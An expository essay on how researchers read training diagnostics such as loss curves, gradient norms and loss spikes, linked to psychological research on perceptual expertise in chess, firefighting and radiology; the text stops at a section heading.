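# How researchers learn to read training diagnostics at a glance

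## What a training diagnostic shows and what it means to read one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, called weights, and a training run sets them. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, measures how badly the network predicts them, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Training a large language model takes hundreds of thousands of these steps on chips that are expensive to run, so the people in charge want to know early if something has gone wrong.

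Researchers judge a training run mostly from its log. A *training diagnostic* is any quantity that the program logs during a run to show how training is going, and researchers usually view it as a line on a plot. Those who do this daily often judge a run within seconds, and they tend to attribute this ability to having seen many runs. "After studying many training loss trajectories one develops an intuition", write Bekman and Foreman (2024) in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a gallery of curves from real training. If they are right, reading a run is a case of *perceptual expertise*, the ability, gained by experience, to see meaningful patterns quickly and accurately where a novice does not. Psychologists have studied this ability at length in radiologists and chess players, but there is little direct evidence about machine-learning researchers.

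### The numbers on the screen

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further. The dashboard for a fine-tuning run typically opens with training loss, validation loss and gradient norm. *The post-training instrument cluster* compares these to a car's speedometer, fuel gauge and temperature light.

*Loss* is a number that measures prediction error. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. At a loss of 3.0, the typical probability given to the correct token is e⁻³, or about 5%. A *loss curve* plots loss against training steps or tokens.

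The loss curve is jagged even when nothing is wrong. At each step the program estimates the loss over all the data by computing the average over a batch *B*, (1/|*B*|) Σ ℓₙ, where ℓₙ is the loss on example *n*. Some batches happen to be harder than others, so the average varies from step to step. This variation is called *batch noise*, and much of the skill of reading a curve is not reacting to it.

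Researchers also compute a *validation loss* on text that they keep out of training. If this text does not overlap with the training text, the model cannot lower its validation loss by memorising training examples, as it can with training loss.

Neither number means much without the *learning rate*, which scales the size of each weight update. The learning rate follows a schedule set in advance. It nearly always rises from near zero during a short warmup, and then it may shrink gradually along a cosine curve, or stay constant for most of the run and drop at the end (warmup-stable-decay). The schedule itself affects the shape of the loss curve. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how loss stays high through the constant phase and then falls sharply as the rate decays. They compare the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at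 the bottom. Large steps bounce the weights between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high, but the weights still move quickly downstream. Smaller steps let the weights settle towards the river, and the loss then falls to reflect the progress they had already made downstream.

The *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The program uses it to compute every update. The *gradient norm* is the gradient's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Many training programs clip the gradient, which means they shrink it whenever the norm exceeds a limit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, reports a limit of 1.0 for every run.

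A gradient norm that rises late in a long run is often harmless, even though it looks alarming. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) shows the norm more than doubling towards the end of a run with a 120-million-parameter model, and derives the cause from weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, while gradient updates enlarge them. In layers that feed into a normalisation step, these two effects balance when the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm equals √(2λ/γ), where λ is the weight decay and γ the learning rate. The balancing ratio therefore doubles when the learning rate falls to a quarter of its value. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that, for most optimisers, gradient norms climb under cosine and linear schedules and stay flatter when the learning rate is constant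 for most of the run.

Finally, researchers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and test them on benchmark questions. In *Techniques for debugging neural networks*, an engineer's list of working rules, jbetker (2023) writes that these *evaluation scores* can expose differences that the loss hides. The scores are also noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one science test ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. A one-point gain on that test between two neighbouring checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved.

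### The patterns and their names

A healthy loss curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly, with jitter throughout. A *plateau* is a stretch where the loss stops falling. It may mean that the model has learned what it can or that the learning rate is wrong, or it may be harmless, as in Wen and colleagues' valley. *Oscillation* is when the loss keeps swinging without settling. Google's machine-learning course advises lowering the learning rate and looking for bad examples in the data. In *overfitting*, training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise.

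A *loss spike* is a sudden rise in the loss. Bekman and Foreman sort spikes by whether recovery is fast, slow or incomplete. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, sorts them by width, because restarting a run uses computing time and narrow spikes often correct themselves. K2-Horizon's largest model had both narrow and wide spikes. In one case, the loss went from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. In a stretch of training that the team discarded, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, spent 151 steps above 2, and was still above its old level some 430 steps after the spike began.

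*Divergence* is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover by itself, and it need not begin with a spike. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained two 404-million-parameter models whose loss curves were nearly identical for most of the run. Late in training, the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise slowly and did not recover. That model's raw output scores, unlike the other's, had grown at an accelerating rate. From the loss alone, both runs would have looked healthy until much of the training budget had been used.

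These names describe shapes and reveal little about causes. Bekman and Foreman, who attribute most spikes to pockets of bad data, admit that many of their explanations are educated guesses. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed the next ones, which suggests that the cause lies in the state of the weights or the optimiser. Some spikes do have a known trigger. *COPUS* (2026) traces those that follow a change of batch size to a running average inside the optimiser that lags behind the new conditions. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the mechanism behind spikes in large pretraining runs in general as an open problem.

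### An invented run

Suppose a small language model trains for 10,000 steps. The learning rate warms up over the first 500 steps, stays at its peak until step 8,000 and then decays to almost zero. The program clips gradients at 1.0, and batch noise moves the loss by about 0.03 either way.

| Step | Learning rate | Training loss | Validation loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near zero | 10.80 | 10.80 | 3.0 |
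| 500 | peak | 5.80 | 5.81 | 0.9 |
| 3,006 | peak | 3.20 | | 0.4 |
| 3,007 | peak | 4.20 | | 6.0 |
| 3,008 | peak | 3.20 | | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | peak | 3.05 | 3.07 | 0.4 |
| 8,000 | peak | 3.00 | 3.02 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | near zero | 2.85 | 2.87 | 0.8 |

At step 1 the model guesses evenly among the possible outputs. At step 3,007 the loss spikes, and that value alone doesn't show whether the batch was odd or the weights were damaged. The loss is back at 3.20 on the next batch, so the weights are fine. The gradient norm also jumps fifteenfold at step 3,007, but clipping cuts the gradient to a sixth of its length before the weight update.

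Between steps 5,000 and 8,000 the loss falls by 0.05, less than the full width of the batch noise. Someone who did not know the schedule might well stop the run here. The loss then falls by a further 0.15 during the 2,000-step decay phase. The gradient norm doubles during this phase, in line with Defazio's account, and a novice who has learned that rising gradients mean trouble would raise a false alarm. Training and validation loss stay 0.02 apart, so there is no sign of overfitting.

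The gradient norm can also help to interpret a plateau. In *COCKPIT*, a paper on a debugging tool for training, Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) construct two runs with virtually the same loss curve. One takes steps that are too small, while the other bounces between the walls of a valley. These problems need opposite remedies, and the loss curve doesn't show which one applies. The researchers suggest using the gradient norm to tell whether progress has stalled because of flat ground or a badly chosen learning rate.

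The gradient norm is more doubtful as an early warning. jbetker's rule is that spikes in the gradient norm start to appear in runs that will soon diverge. The K2-Horizon team estimated the odds of a loss spike from the preceding gradient norms and found a signal only in the last ten steps, where each standard deviation increase in the norm multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps before the onset added nothing measurable. Both claims could hold, since one is about divergence and the other about loss spikes, but only the K2-Horizon team reports counts to support its claim.

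### What the display does to the curve

Most plotting tools smooth the line. Exponential smoothing plots *s*ₜ = *w* *s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *w*) *y*ₜ, where *y*ₜ is the new measurement and *w* is the smoothing weight. Weights & Biases, whose software logs training runs, gives this formula in its help page *Smooth line plots*, with a correction for the first few points. With *w* = 0.95, the invented spike of 1.00 becomes a bump of 0.05. A rise of 1.00 that lasted 100 steps would reach almost its full height, but after ten steps the smoothed line would have climbed only 0.40. Smoothing therefore flattens narrow spikes and keeps wide ones but shows them late. Stanford DAWN's *Automatic Time Series Smoothing with ASAP* (2017) warns that enough smoothing leaves a straight line.

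Smoothing also biases the line upward while loss is falling, because the average still includes older, higher values. At *w* = 0.95 the average lags by 19 steps, so during the invented run's warmup, when loss drops by 0.01 a step, the line is about 0.19 too high. *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing* illustrates the same bias on real graphs. Weights & Biases helps by showing the raw data as a faint line by default.

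A plot may drop points before any smoothing. By default, Weights & Biases divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. If a bucket covered steps 3,001 to 3,020, the line would pass through the value at step 3,020, and the spike would not show unless the user had turned on shading for the minimum and maximum or zoomed in. An optional faster mode plots 1,500 random points, so a one-step spike in a run of 10,000 steps has a 15% chance of appearing.

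The range of the vertical axis also affects how large a change looks. On a scale from 0 to 11, the final improvement from 3.00 to 2.85 takes up about 1% of the height. On an axis cropped to 2.8–3.2, it fills more than a third, but ordinary batch noise looks like large swings and the spike runs off the top. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, which suits the gradient norm. The rise from 0.4 to 0.8 covers 15% of a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 10, but under 7% of a linear one from 0 to 6. Automatic cropping can hide a curve. *Ignore outliers setting can hide entire series*, a bug report about the plotting tool TensorBoard reposted by Lightrun, describes a validation curve that stayed invisible until about step 2,500 because its values lay outside the range the software had chosen.

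### Four tasks under one word

"Reading" a run covers at least four tasks. The reader may detect that something is odd, name it, forecast the rest of the run, or decide what to do.

Detection is the easiest to automate. The K2 reports compare each loss with the median *m* of its recent history and compute *z* = (*y* − *m*) / (1.4826 × MAD), where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures typical jitter. Anything above 5 counts as a spike. If the denominator is 0.03, the invented spike scores 33. Naming is harder, since the first step of a narrow spike can look exactly like the first step of a wide one. Forecasting is a separate problem. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how far language models can predict a curve from its beginning, but explicitly leaves scoring the decision to stop for future work. A researcher could forecast well and decide badly,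 or the reverse, because the decision also depends on things the curve doesn't show, such as the age of the last checkpoint and the cost of a lost day.

All four tasks can draw on both explicit rules and perceptual skill. The rules can each be stated in a sentence. For example, a flat curve during warmup need not mean that training has converged, and a loss level on one data mixture is not comparable with the level on another. (When K2-Horizon's largest model moved to new data, its average loss went from 0.88 to 1.10 without a spike.) A newcomer can learn such rules from a page in an afternoon. Perceptual skill is the ability to pick the relevant shape out of a noisy line quickly, perhaps without being able to explain how. It comes through *perceptual learning*: lasting improvement in picking out relevant information from a display through practice with it. Speed alone does not show which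 kind of knowledge an expert is using, because one who glances at the invented plateau and says "leave it" may be seeing something in the line or may just know the schedule.

### Scoring a reader

Research on medical diagnosis has standard ways to measure such judgements, and they carry over to training runs without much trouble. One is *AUC*, the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Suppose a reader rates seven runs for suspicion on a scale of 1 to 10. Three of them later failed, with ratings of 9, 6 and 4, and four stayed healthy, with ratings of 7, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing every failed run with every healthy one makes twelve pairs. The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the failed run has the higher rating, with ties counted as half. The run rated 9 is higher in all four of its pairs, and the runs rated 6 and 4 are each higher in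 three, so the reader's AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and the maximum is 1.

The usefulness of a warning depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases that are abnormal, even though AUC does not. Suppose a reader flags 90% of failing runs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half of 1,000 runs fail, the reader makes 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so a flag is right 90% of the time. If only 20 of the 1,000 fail, the same reader makes 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so a flag is right 16% of the time. The *cue validity* of a sign, or how reliably it goes with the outcome people take it to indicate, falls in the same way. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when failures are this rare, because calling every run healthy would score 98%.

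Prevalence also depends on what counts as a case. The first phase of K2-Horizon's largest run had 83 spike episodes in the 210,000 steps that led to the final model, or roughly one per 2,500 steps. A monitor that tests every step works at a far lower prevalence than a researcher who opens a plot because a colleague is worried.

### Plots, alerts and summaries

Automatic alerts with explicit rules have replaced some manual monitoring, so a researcher may never open the plot. K2-Horizon's monitor checks only the recent training loss, every 30 minutes. If ten consecutive steps all exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, it rolls the run back to a saved checkpoint. A looser test, on five steps with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only notifies the engineers. These thresholds are absolute loss values, so someone has to reset them when the normal range shifts.

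An *agent summary* is an account of a run written by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on its own, after it has read the logs. The researcher gets this summary instead of the plots. For the invented run, the plots would show the researcher the whole shape, though the display would affect how it looked. A monitor of the K2-Horizon type, with its thresholds reset for this run, would not have raised an alert, because the spike lasted one step. A summary might read: "Final loss 2.85; one brief spike at step 3,007, recovered; no intervention needed." This summary is accurate but omits the 3,000-step plateau.

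## Theories of how experts come to recognise patterns

A researcher who glances at a plateau and leaves the run alone has matched a shape on the screen to something in memory. Psychologists disagree about whether that something is a stock of familiar fragments, a trained habit of looking at the right features, or a collection of remembered cases. They developed these theories by studying chess players, musicians, doctors and fire commanders, so applying them to training runs is an extrapolation. The theories lead to different advice about how many runs newcomers should look at, which ones, and whether they need to be told how each one ended.

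### Chunks

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players choose a move. Grandmasters found good moves sooner, though they did not consider more moves or look further ahead. De Groot also briefly showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after looking for two to five seconds. The weakest player, a good amateur, managed about 50%.

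To test whether a better general memory could explain this result, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, added boards with randomly placed pieces. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each saw a board for five seconds. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly from memory, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. On random boards, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

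Chase and Simon concluded that chess players remember a board in *chunks*, familiar patterns that they recognise as single units, such as a castled king behind its row of pawns. Anyone can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, but a master's items contain more pieces. A random board has few familiar patterns, so players must remember nearly every piece as a separate item.

The researchers used pauses between piece placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a separate task, players copied a board that stayed in view. They usually placed successive pieces from a single glance no more than two seconds apart, so the researchers treated any longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk defended each other, stood side by side or shared a colour far more often than expected by chance. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces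 and the beginner's 2.4. Of the master's 77 chunks across 14 positions, 60 were of three types: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one colour. The master also recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 against 5.3, which did not fit the theory because both should have been able to hold the same number.

Gobet and Simon (1996) later corrected the finding about random boards in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. They collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had one player at each level. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. It fits the theory, because a player who knows more patterns will find more of them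 on a random board by chance.

### How many patterns a master knows

The often-quoted figure of 50,000 chunks is an estimate based on a 1973 program by Simon and Gilmartin that stored patterns of chess pieces and used them to rebuild boards. The program did better than strong amateurs but worse than masters. Extrapolating from its scores, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a grandmaster's performance would take between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and 50,000, roughly the size of an educated person's vocabulary, became the usual shorthand.

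The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the figure of 50,000 patterns too high, because a player who can recognise a pattern in either colour and anywhere on the board needs to store it only once. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this objection with a program that stored each pattern with its exact squares. They trained it on grandmaster positions, then had it rebuild new positions and their mirror images. Its recall averaged 65% on normal boards and 63% on boards flipped from top to bottom, which amounts to swapping the colours. Recall fell to 53% on boards flipped from left to right, which puts the kings in unusual places. Left-right flipping lowered recall by an average of 11.4 percentage points for the program and 10.3 for 25 human players. People therefore seem to store patterns together with their locations, and Holding's argument for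 a smaller number fails, though the figure of 50,000 still rests on simulation.

If reading plots works in the same way, a reader has to learn a flat stretch during warmup and a flat stretch just before the learning rate decays as separate patterns. An unfamiliar axis scale or smoothing setting could also make a known pattern hard to recognise.

In the simulation, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns, so going from 10,000 patterns to 20,000 helped only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The program learned without feedback, storing patterns from the positions it was shown and using no information about who went on to win.

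### Templates

Two findings are hard to reconcile with Chase and Simon's theory that chunks sit in short-term memory. Half a minute of another task should erase chunks held there, but in a 1976 experiment that Gobet describes, Neil Charness found that such a delay lowered recall by only 6 to 8%. Players can also look at four or five boards in a row and rebuild all of them fairly well.

Gobet and Simon's *template theory* deals with both findings. A template is a large chunk with slots. Its core is about a dozen chess pieces that always appear in a certain kind of position, such as the one that follows a popular opening. The slots hold whatever varies from game to game, and a player can fill each slot in about a second. The player then has to keep only one template in mind for each board.

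Templates also help to explain why chess mastery takes about ten years. Gobet estimates that learning one chunk takes about eight seconds, so learning 50,000 chunks would take only 111 hours. Gobet and Simon estimate that a template may take hours to learn, and a master has several thousand.

A researcher might have a template for a run with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Its core would be a steep fall in the loss, a long flat stretch and a late drop, with slots for the peak learning rate, the final loss and any spikes. The researcher would see the invented run as the usual shape with one narrow spike, and would notice if the late drop were missing.

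Holding proposed instead that masters search and evaluate better than weaker players and draw on general principles that they hold mostly in words. Teachers could presumably pass on much of this knowledge by explaining it. The speed of recognition counts against this theory as a full account. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters replaced about 70% of the pieces after seeing a board for one second, which leaves little time for verbal reasoning.

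### Learning what to look at

A loss curve isn't divided into distinct units the way a chess position is divided into pieces, so a novice may not know whether to attend to its height, its slope or the size of its jitter. Research on perceptual learning starts from this problem. Psychology in Action's *Perceptual Learning* summarises three trends that the psychologist Eleanor Gibson described in a 1969 book: people come to make finer distinctions, direct their attention better and take in what they need more efficiently.

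The Kellman Lab's page *Perceptual Learning* distinguishes *discovery* from *fluency*. Discovery means finding the information that matters for a task, including relations the learner did not notice before. Fluency means picking up that information faster and with less attention. A newcomer to training runs might discover that a jump's size relative to the usual jitter matters more than its absolute height. Once fluent, they would see that a jump is large relative to the jitter without having to work it out.

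Experiments can measure fluency directly. In *Music-reading expertise alters visual spatial resolution for musical notation*, expert music readers needed to see a sequence of four notes for 466 milliseconds to match it, while novices needed 1,281. With four letters the times were 210 and 236 milliseconds, too close to count as a difference, so generally faster vision does not explain the experts' advantage. *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing* reports that people who practised telling Japanese characters apart extracted information from them faster, and that their learning carried over to new characters.

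Kellman and Massey (2013) argue in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise* that perceptual learning plays a larger part in abstract and symbolic subjects than theorists and teachers have recognised. Reading a training run is a symbolic task of this kind, because researchers can't see a network's weights improve and rely on plots instead.

Perceptual learning may also be how people acquire chunks. *Multisensory perception as an associative learning process* notes that the psychologist Robert Goldstone lists four mechanisms of perceptual learning, including *unitisation*, in which someone comes to see several parts as a single whole.

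### Matching new cases to old ones

*Exemplar theories* hold that people store individual cases along with their categories, and judge a new case by its similarity to all of them. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* sets out the usual calculation. The similarity of a new case *x* to category *A* is

*S*(*x*) = Σ e^(−*c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)),

where the sum runs over every remembered case *y* in the category, *d* is the distance between two cases, and *c* controls how fast similarity fades with distance. The person chooses the category with the larger total. A rival *prototype theory* compares the new case only with the average of each category.

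The prototype and exemplar theories can disagree. Suppose a researcher remembers three harmless loss spikes that lasted 1, 2 and 9 steps, and three damaging ones that lasted 6, 8 and 10. A new spike has lasted 9 steps. It looks damaging under the prototype theory because 9 is closer to the damaging spikes' average of 8 than to the harmless spikes' average of 4. Under the exemplar theory, with *c* = 1, its similarity to the harmless spikes is e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁷ + e⁰, or about 1.00, and its similarity to the damaging ones is e⁻³ + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹, or about 0.79, so it looks harmless. The harmless spike that also lasted 9 steps outweighs all three damaging ones. Giving it that much weight is useful if it was the first of a kind, but misleading if it was a fluke.

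Exemplar theory can also explain why judgements get faster. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Multiple Memory Systems During Category Learning* describes Thomas Palmeri's version, in which stored cases race to be retrieved and those most similar to the new case are retrieved fastest. Each retrieved case adds evidence for its own category until there is enough to decide, so a person with many similar cases in memory should decide sooner. In Palmeri's 1997 experiments, people who could sort objects by similarity became automatic sooner than people who had to find a rule. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* suggests that medical experts have more cases in memory than novices and may rely less on simple rules, but leaves testing experts to further research.

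### What the theories imply about practice

The theories are partly compatible. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review of how doctors read scans, lists chunks and templates among several mechanisms that could work together. But each theory, taken alone, implies a different way to train newcomers.

| | Chunks and templates | Perceptual learning | Remembered cases |
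|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Very many patterns, with shrinking gains | Enough to find the useful features, then more for speed | Even a few will do if they closely resemble the new case |
| Variety | The learner must meet each pattern in its usual place | Irrelevant features must vary, so that the learner can discard them | Cases must cover the whole range, including rare failures |
| Feedback | Unnecessary for storing a pattern, necessary for linking it to the right action | Helps the learner to find out which features matter | The learner must know how every case turned out |
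| Words alone | Can name a pattern but not store it | Can direct attention but not give speed | Add no cases to memory |

A single chess game passes through dozens of positions, and one long training run may contain several spikes, a plateau and a change of data. So even if a skilled reader of training runs did know 50,000 patterns, we could not infer from that how many runs they had seen.

Seeing varied runs matters most clearly for discovering which features signal failure. A newcomer whose failed runs all used one data mixture might learn to associate failure with a particular loss level, and would then misjudge healthy runs on another mixture. In exemplar theory, people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. If teams mostly publish the runs that worked, a newcomer who looked only at published curves would have few remembered failures to compare with a new run.

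Doctors learn a verbal rule for recognising melanoma, known as ABCD: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and a diameter above six millimetres. However, different types of skin lesion can share these features. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* cites research suggesting that such rules are not very effective and that skill depends more on pattern recognition. Verbal rules for loss spikes could have the same weakness, since it can be hard to judge whether a spike is "wide" or "narrow" while it is still in progress. Experiments that train novices on labelled images test these predictions more directly.

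### Deciding by recognition

After recognising a spike, a researcher still has to decide what to do about it. The best-known account of how experts get from recognition to action comes from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents. The commanders usually didn't compare options at all, although the researchers had expected them to compare two instead of many when under time pressure.

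The researchers identified 156 decision points, where more than one course of action was possible. At 127 of them (81%), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what such situations call for. At 18 (under 12%), the commander compared options, although the report's discussion gives this number as 16. At the other 11, the commander had to devise something new.

Commanders seldom thought of one particular earlier fire, and interviewers who asked specifically about this found three examples. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back. The researchers inferred that hundreds of similar fires had merged into prototypes in the commanders' memories. The rarity of specific recollections is only weak evidence against exemplar theory, because stored cases could affect a judgement without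 being recalled individually.

Klein and colleagues called their model *recognition-primed decision*: the expert recognises a situation as typical and checks the first action that comes to mind. If people who watch training runs think as fire commanders do, the spike in the invented run would go like this:

1. The researcher takes in the cues. At step 3,007 the loss has jumped from 3.20 to 4.20 and the gradient norm from 0.4 to 6.0. The learning rate is at its peak and the data mixture has not changed.
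2. These cues fit a familiar type, the narrow spike.
3. With the type come expectations. The loss should be back near 3.20 within a few steps.
4. The researcher also knows which goals matter in such a case, namely to protect the weights and to avoid wasting computing time.
5. A typical action comes to mind, which is to wait. Rolling back to a checkpoint is next in line.
6. The researcher imagines waiting. If the loss stays high, the run loses a few more steps and can still go back to the same checkpoint. That is acceptable, so the researcher waits.

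At step 3,008 the loss is back at 3.20, and the researcher needs to do nothing more. If it had still been at 4.20 ten steps later, the researcher would have had to reconsider what kind of spike this was and use the rollback. Imagining the rollback might remind the researcher of Chen and colleagues' postponed spikes, and lead them to consider lowering the learning rate as well.

The expectations in step 3 help experts notice when a first impression is wrong. One commander led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. The commander could not explain this, but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The commander attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought the cue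 was the mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

The model also shows how experts miss things. Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a highway sign. In under a minute, the commander imagined using a standard harness, then a standard strap, then the same strap in a new way, and rejected each in turn. The fourth idea was a firefighter's ladder belt, and the crew used it. The belt was made to fit over thick protective coats, so the woman slipped out of it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. A plain rope would have been simpler and safer, but firefighters no longer thought of rope as rescue equipment, and it never came to mind. Someone who checks one action at a time and takes the first that seems workable may never consider a better one.

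Experts recognised little in situations outside their experience. When an oil tank burned at a pumping station, local chiefs who had never seen such a fire argued over options for days. "Our heads were like stone," one said. The fire took a week to contain, and the chiefs succeeded largely because they called in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size.

### What experts can report about themselves

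The fireground percentages rest on commanders' memories of their own thinking, and Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot say accurately what influenced a judgement. As precautions, Klein and colleagues let each commander tell the whole story before asking questions, and then rebuilt the timeline. They also asked first about deliberate comparison of options, so a commander who wanted to please them would have reported more comparison.

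Their coding is harder to defend. Commanders rarely felt that they had made a decision, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, including some that only a novice would consider. Counting such moments as decisions raises the share attributed to recognition. The team did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same moment the same way. It also did not set out to measure whether the decisions were right, and it found errors in some. On the other hand, it chose unusual incidents, in which commanders had more to deliberate about than at a routine fire. The team offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not firm proof. Recognition was probably the commanders' usual method, but "over 80%" is a rough figure.

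Experts may also be unable to name what they recognise. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a 1993 study of neonatal intensive care nurses by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers took them through specific incidents in detail and listed the cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme for new nurses.

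A researcher who says "this run looks wrong" but cannot explain why may therefore be responding to something real. The nurses' case also complicates the claim that words are of little use, because once someone has found the cues, a teacher can tell newcomers where to look. The hard part was finding the cues, and asking the experts did not work.

### When a fast judgement deserves trust

Klein, who studied experts with good intuitions, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuitions fail, wrote a joint paper on when to trust a professional's intuition. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer highly valid cues, and the person must have had adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid and clear feedback.

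Fire commanders and nurses probably meet both conditions. A building that is about to collapse, or a baby that is about to fall ill, very probably gives early signs. A trader who predicts the price of a single stock fails the first condition, because the price would already reflect any valid public sign, so practice cannot help. Cues need not be perfect, since good poker players learn to recognise favourable bets even though the game involves a lot of luck. Whether training runs meet the first condition depends on how well the rest of a curve can be predicted from its start.

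People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without handwashing between patients, and so spread the disease. Researchers could face a milder version of this problem with training runs, because someone who stops every run that looks doomed never finds out which would have recovered.

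Confidence in an intuition is a poor indicator of whether it is sound. Kahneman discovered this while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each candidate would perform, even after results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how well the evidence agrees, regardless of its quality. People can therefore become too sure when several weak signs repeat the same information. On a training dashboard, training loss and validation loss often fall together, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two independent signs would be.

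Skill in one task doesn't necessarily extend to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert with firm figures such as unpaid invoices but much less reliable at spotting fraud. Similarly, a researcher who is quick to detect spikes could still be bad at forecasting the final loss, and might feel equally sure about both.

The main evidence against expert judgement comes from comparisons with simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had both predicted outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the experts had. In 2000 a review of 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8, with no real difference in the other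 65.

Inconsistency explains much of the gap. Unlike a formula, a person often gives different answers when shown the same information twice. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to each of 11 scores, and built a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

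Kahneman and Klein argue that people normally find strong, simple cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback, so they do not take these results to mean that experts are incompetent. Formulas do better than people where cues are weak, because statistics can detect faint regularities and a formula applies them consistently. Formulas also do better at very predictable tasks, where a person's main weakness is an occasional lapse of attention. Scanning a log for spikes every half hour, as K2-Horizon's monitor does, looks like one of these predictable tasks.

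To build a formula, designers need to know which variables matter, have a reliable measure of the outcome, and collect a set of similar cases. Conditions must also stay stable enough that the formula does not go out of date, as K2-Horizon's fixed loss thresholds do when the data mixture changes.

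## Experiments on glancing at medical images and on training novices

Of the experts psychologists have studied, radiologists probably do the work most like reading a training run. They look for rare abnormalities in a noisy display, and later events usually show whether they were right. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) gives the prevalence of cancer in breast screening as about 0.3%. Healthy tissue varies so much between women that a tumour can look normal. A biopsy or a later scan settles most cases, so researchers can collect images with known outcomes, show them to people under controlled conditions and score the answers. None of these experiments used a training run, so applying their results to loss curves is an extrapolation.

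Radiologists are an imperfect standard. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports that they misread about a third of images that contain an abnormality, a rate that has not improved in seventy years. In ordinary practice, where many images are normal, the error rate is about 4%. In most errors, the radiologist never noticed the abnormality.

### What radiologists see in a glance

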